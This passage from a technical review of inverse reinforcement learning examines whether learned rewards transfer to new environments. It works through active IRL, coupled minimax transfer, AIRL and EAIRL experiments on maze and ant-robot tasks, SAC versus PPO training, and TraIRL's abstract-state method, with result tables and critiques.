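A learner that can choose its environments can look for ones that differ in useful ways. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner with a fixed list of environments and a limited number of demonstrations. It first tries each environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the parts of the reward that are still uncertain would most affect the expert's behaviour.

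After n rounds, the worst loss across the listed environments falls as about 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The loss falls faster than the error in the estimated reward, which shrinks as about 1/√n, because near the optimum the loss depends on the square of that error. The number of listed environments affects only the length of the first phase. In an environment outside the list, any part of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals adds an error that further demonstrations cannot reduce.

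Villin and colleagues tested this on random decision problems with 20 states, 5 actions and ten available environments. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. In one set of tests, the ten environments were all about equally different from each other. In the other, some were near-duplicates and some were very different.

| Method | Loss × 100, evenly varied | Loss × 100, unevenly varied |
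|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice mattered most when the environments varied unevenly. With demonstrations from only one environment, behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action probabilities, did better in new environments than learning a reward (last two rows). So when the data leave the reward ambiguous, the learned reward can transfer worse than a copy of the policy.

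In a second test with 100 small mazes, actively choosing the mazes needed only 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking them in turn reached with 100. The active method often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An entropy-regularized expert moves at random in such a maze, which shows that the reward is the same everywhere it can reach.

The version that did best needed only a fifth of the demonstrations, but it skips the first phase, which the proof requires. The proof also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is entropy-regularized with a known entropy weight. All the experiments used problems small enough to list every state.

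### Using the target while learning the reward

Assuming part of the reward also removes the ambiguity. If we know the reward of one action in every state, Theorem 1 gives one equation per state for the unknown v, and these equations have exactly one solution. Economists often do this, for example by setting the reward of doing nothing to zero. One environment is then enough to determine the reward, but a wrong assumption distorts all the other rewards.

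Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an assumption of this kind and ask how best to use limited data. Their coupled minimax method solves the source and target equations together, so that the target solution corrects for error left over from fitting the source equations. The more obvious approach, estimating the reward in the source environment and then using it to plan in the target, passes that error directly into the target reward. With the coupled method, the leftover error has no effect on the target values to a first approximation, although errors in the estimated source dynamics still affect them.

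They compared the two approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target. At the lowest entropy weight they tried for the target, the coupled method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But the better value estimates did not change many decisions, and the loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

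The method assumes that the source expert is exactly optimal for reward plus entropy, and the main analysis also treats the expert's action probabilities as known. The method also needs source data that covers the states and actions that matter in the target.

### If the expert is not as assumed

Skalse and Abate found that, under the entropy-regularized model, a learner can be wrong only about the entropy weight if the learned reward is to rank all policies correctly. A wrong weight only rescales the reward. If the learner assumes the wrong dynamics or discount factor, even the policy that is optimal under the learned reward may be wrong.

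A safety limit can also mislead a learner that does not account for it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2. An entropy-regularized expert would take the second action 88 per cent of the time, but the limit holds it to 75 per cent. A learner that ignores the limit infers a difference of 1.1 between the rewards, and predicts that the expert would still take the second action only 75 per cent of the time without the limit. A learner that accounts for the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1.

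Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their guarantees to imperfect experts by adding an error term that depends on how far the experts are from optimal, and Villin and colleagues do the same. Even a slight imperfection can matter when the environments are nearly uninformative. In the two-state example, if the second expert takes action 0 in state 0 half a percentage point too often, its behaviour matches that of an optimal expert with the opposite reward.

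## What experiments in simulated control tasks found

The theory above mostly concerns problems small enough to list every state. A simulated robot has a continuous range of positions and speeds, and AIRL's theorems do not say whether training will find the right reward there. Fu and colleagues tested this with a procedure that later studies have followed:

1. Train an expert on a known reward and record its behaviour.
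2. Run the IRL method on the recordings in the source environment, with the reward hidden.
3. Change the environment and train a new policy there on the learned reward.
4. Score the new policy by the true reward.

To interpret the result, it helps to compare it with the scores of a policy trained on the true reward in the target environment and of the source policy used there unchanged. If a policy trained on the learned reward scores no better than the unchanged source policy, inferring the reward did not help.

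The procedure requires a reward that the experimenters already know and an expert trained to maximize it, and neither is available when the demonstrators are human. A low score is also ambiguous, because the learned reward may be wrong or the reinforcement learning algorithm may have failed to find the behaviour that maximizes it.

### AIRL's first results

The smallest test used the random 16-state problems, with a reward of 1 for acting in state 0. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the new policy was optimal under new transition probabilities. With a state-action reward, AIRL recovered the advantage, and the new policy did only slightly better than acting at random. The theory predicts this, because the advantage holds the same information as the expert's policy, and the expert's choices are of little use once every action has new random effects.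 Poor policy training is an unlikely explanation, since value iteration can solve problems this small almost exactly.

Fu and colleagues also tried two continuous tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. A wall forces it to go round on the left in the source version and on the right in the target version. In the second, a four-legged robot called the "ant" learns to run forwards. In the target version, its two front legs are shrunk and disabled. The table gives mean scores over five runs, and higher scores are better.

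| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Copied GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Whole-trajectory method, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Whole-trajectory method, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |

State-only AIRL almost matched the true-reward score in the maze and reached about 41 per cent of it on the disabled ant. The intact ant runs sideways, but the disabled one learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs. State-action AIRL did about as well as the copied policy in the maze, and neither got the disabled ant to move forwards. The earlier whole-trajectory method learned poorly even in the source environment and failed with both state-only and state-action rewards, so restricting the reward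 to states was not enough by itself.

Each of these tasks has only one target environment, and a wrong reward can pass a single test. In the three-state example, a reward that included only a little shaping still led the agent to A after the swap.

AIRL's reward term in these continuous tasks was also a linear function of its inputs, while the shaping term was a small neural network. The theory does not require a linear reward, but a linear reward suits a task like running, where the true reward is mostly forward speed, which a robot's observations often include. The good ant result may therefore be partly due to the simplicity of the reward, and a task with a more complicated reward would be a harder test.

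### The missing action penalty

The state-only restriction lowered scores even when the environment stayed the same. When Fu and colleagues used AIRL purely for imitation, with 50 demonstrations per task, the state-only version scored 891.9 on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, compared with 1,839.8 for the state-action version. The difference was smaller on the intact ant (1,089.3 against 1,238.6) and negligible for a swimming robot.

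Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that this happens because the true reward in such tasks usually includes a penalty for large actions, which a state-only reward cannot represent. They found that a disabled ant trained on AIRL's state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. In their imitation tests with 20 demonstrations, restricting the reward to states reduced AIRL's Half-Cheetah score from 1,826 to 121.

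Their own method, EAIRL, lets the reward depend on actions. It also replaces AIRL's shaping function h, which can take any form, with an estimate of "empowerment", a measure of how much the agent's choice of action influences the next state. EAIRL also adds a term based on empowerment to the policy's training. The scores below are means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
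|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.7 ± 14.4 |
| EAIRL, state-action reward | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.4 ± 43.2 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.5 ± 27.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.1 ± 14.4 |

State-only AIRL again reached about 41 per cent of the true-reward score on the ant, while EAIRL reached 81 per cent. These results do not show that the missing action penalty held state-only AIRL back, because AIRL's state-action version could represent the penalty and did much worse. A more direct test would be to train a policy on the true reward without the penalty and see whether its score also falls to about 40 per cent.

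Theory does not explain EAIRL's success either. Write Φ for empowerment. If the dynamics are deterministic and training ends with the policy matching the expert, the discriminator formula gives

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + Φ(s) − γΦ(s')

where s' is the state that follows s and a in the source. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, this is the reward for which Φ would be the expert's value function. It equals the true reward up to a constant only if empowerment and the expert's value differ by a constant. There is no general reason why they should, since a robot's influence over its next state is not the same thing as how far it can expect to run. Otherwise the learned reward still contains folded shaping, which happened to do little damage with this maze and this ant.

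*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* also drops the state-only restriction. Its method, DARL, is designed to remove information about the source dynamics from the discriminator's inputs.

### A wrong reward or a badly trained policy

The 2018 experiments trained their continuous-control policies with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which learns only from data collected by the current policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and also rewards the policy for entropy, with a weight α. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) replaced TRPO with SAC in AIRL and repeated both transfer tests.

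Arnob also trained policies with SAC on the true reward. On the disabled ant, they averaged 1,089 over ten runs, against 315.5 and 432.7 for TRPO in the two earlier studies. The comparison is rough because training lengths may differ, but the earlier true-reward scores seem far below what the disabled ant can achieve. AIRL's 41 per cent is therefore a ratio between the scores of two policies, both of which TRPO may have trained poorly.

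Arnob's agents solved the new maze using the learned state-only reward, but their scores varied widely between runs. They failed on the disabled ant, although they had imitated the expert well in the source environment. Arnob then started each maze episode at a random point up to 100 steps along a trained agent's route, which raised the scores and made them more consistent. This change helps the policy explore without correcting the reward, so at least some of the trouble in the maze came from policy training.

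Zhang, Liu and colleagues separated the two causes more systematically. They learned rewards with either SAC or proximal policy optimization (PPO), which, like TRPO, uses only fresh data. They then trained target policies on each reward with either algorithm. The tests covered the original maze and ant transfers, two transfers to a more complicated maze, and one to an ant with legs twice as long, with five runs each.

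Learning the reward with PPO in the source and then training a policy with SAC in the target did best overall, and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Using PPO for both steps also did well in the original maze, but fell behind elsewhere. Since both combinations learn the reward in the same way, the gap probably comes from policy training in the target. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm was used in the target. The published results are learning curves, with no table of final scores.

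They also tested rewards saved at different points late in training, and all transferred well. This is reassuring because Fu and colleagues had warned that the reward at the end of training can be hard to optimize from scratch.

### Why rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly

Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame SAC's entropy bonus. Their theorem says that if SAC-based AIRL learns a reward r' that reproduces the expert's policy, then

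r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s) + γαE[log π_E(a'|s')]

Here f is the difference between the two Q-functions, as in Theorem 5.1. The last term, which is new, equals −γα times the expert's expected entropy in the next state, so it depends on the source dynamics. They argue that without SAC's bonus, this term disappears and the reward can transfer.

The extra term depends on the assumption that the expert is not entropy-regularized. The proof uses an ordinary Q-function for the expert and an entropy-regularized one for the learner. If both have the same entropy weight, α log π_E appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the equation in Theorem 5.1.

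The theorem does not work well for a strict maximizer either. When one action is best in each state, a strict maximizer has zero entropy, so the extra term is zero. An optimal SAC policy also gives every action some probability, so it can match a strict maximizer exactly only if all actions are equally good in every state.

Switching to PPO does not remove entropy from AIRL either, because the policy's reward, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus with weight 1. SAC adds a second bonus, which could cause trouble for a different reason than the one in the theorem. Once the policy matches the expert, f − log π is zero everywhere, but SAC still gains by acting more randomly.

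The later paper by Zhang, Zhou and Zhou assumes an entropy-regularized expert and attributes the problem to variance instead. They argue that an algorithm that reuses old data must weight each action by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, which makes the updates noisier. If the old policy chose an action half the time and the current one chooses it 86 per cent of the time, the weights are 1.72 for that action and 0.28 for the alternative, whereas with fresh data both would be 1. However, standard SAC does not use these ratios. It learns a value for each stored action and draws the following action from the current policy, as in the update that Arnob gives. The calculation therefore does not show that reusing old data destabilizes reward learning, although it may.

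Another possible explanation is that the two papers transfer log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, while the theory concerns g(s), AIRL's separate reward term. Their algorithm does not specify which policy π stands for in the target environment. If π is the new policy, the transferred quantity is f plus an entropy bonus. This is harmless when g depends only on the state, because f then consists of g and next-state shaping, which remains valid when the dynamics change.

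If π is the final source policy, the transferred reward becomes less informative as imitation improves, and it is zero everywhere once the policy matches the expert. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that SAC-based AIRL imitated experts faster and better than the PPO version in four standard tasks, so it might transfer worse for that reason. Repeating the experiments with g(s) alone would test this explanation. Arnob transferred the state-only term and still failed on the ant, so the explanation is unlikely to account for every poor result with SAC.

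### Rewards over abstract states

A state-only reward can also fail for a reason unrelated to shaping. An ant with disabled legs may move through postures that the demonstrations don't contain, and the learned reward for those postures is a guess. In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) try to avoid this by ignoring details that change between environments. For example, the ant's torso moves similarly whichever legs are disabled, so a reward based on the torso should transfer better than one based on the legs.

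A method called TraIRL uses demonstrations from two source environments to learn what the reward should ignore. One neural network compresses the states of both environments into shared abstract states, and a separate network for each environment reconstructs the original states from them. A discriminator compares the abstract states that the expert and the learner visit. TraIRL then fits a reward that depends only on the abstract state, so that a policy trained on that reward visits the same abstract states as the expert.

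Gui and Doshi compared TraIRL with AIRL-ME, a version of AIRL for several environments, and with RIME and I2L, two methods designed for changes in dynamics. In the Half-Cheetah test, each source environment disables one leg, while both legs work in the target. In the ant tests, the sources and targets disable different pairs of legs. The table shows mean true rewards in the target environments.

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled |
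|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL-ME | 3,726 | 2,098 | 2,190 |
| RIME | 4,061 | 2,191 | 2,188 |
| I2L | 4,513 | 2,585 | 2,618 |
| TraIRL | 5,835 | 2,918 | 3,157 |
| Expert in the target | 6,420 | 3,369 | 3,591 |

TraIRL reached 87 to 91 per cent of the expert's score. It scored about the same as I2L in the four source environments, higher in two and lower in two, so its advantage came from transfer rather than better imitation.

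Gui and Doshi say that AIRL's claims about transfer lack theoretical guarantees, and that its rewards are too closely tied to the expert's trajectories to train new policies from scratch. The first criticism is too strong, because Theorem C.1 provides a limited guarantee. The second is similar to the warning from Fu and colleagues, but AIRL's maze result is evidence against it as a general claim. In Gui and Doshi's tests, AIRL-ME reached about 60 per cent of the expert's score.

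TraIRL's guarantee does not cover what happens when an agent trains on the learned reward in the target. Gui and Doshi call a reward transferable if the policy it produces in the source visits nearly the same abstract states as the best policy in the target. The earlier state-only reward for the three-state environment, which was 10 too high at S and 9 too low at A and B, meets this definition even if the abstract states are the original ones. In the source, a strict maximizer with this reward alternates between S and A, which is also the best behaviour in a target where the agent can wait in S. But an agent trained on the reward in that target would wait in S forever.

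They report that abstraction reduces the distances between the states experts visit in different environments, as evidence that it brings the environments closer together. For one source and target pair of ant environments, the distance falls from 2.82 to 0.71. But these distances depend on the scale of the coordinates, so a network that shrank every state would also reduce them. A fairer measure is the ratio of this distance to the distance between the two source environments, which falls from 1.78 to 0.33. By this measure, the target is farther away after abstraction, because the ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.2. For Half-Cheetah, the same ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.7 for one source and stays at 1.5 for the other. The transfer scores are better evidence for the method than these distances.

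Gui and Doshi also tested transfer between tasks with a simulated robot arm. The arm learned from demonstrations of feeding a disabled person, who kept still in one source environment and had tremors in the other. In the target environment, it had to scratch the person's itch. TraIRL scored −3.8, against −10.1 for the next-best method and −1.2 for the expert. Because the goal had changed as well as the dynamics, Gui and Doshi gave every method an extra reward for reaching the new goal. The scores therefore reflect both the learned reward and this bonus, which already specifies where the robot should go.
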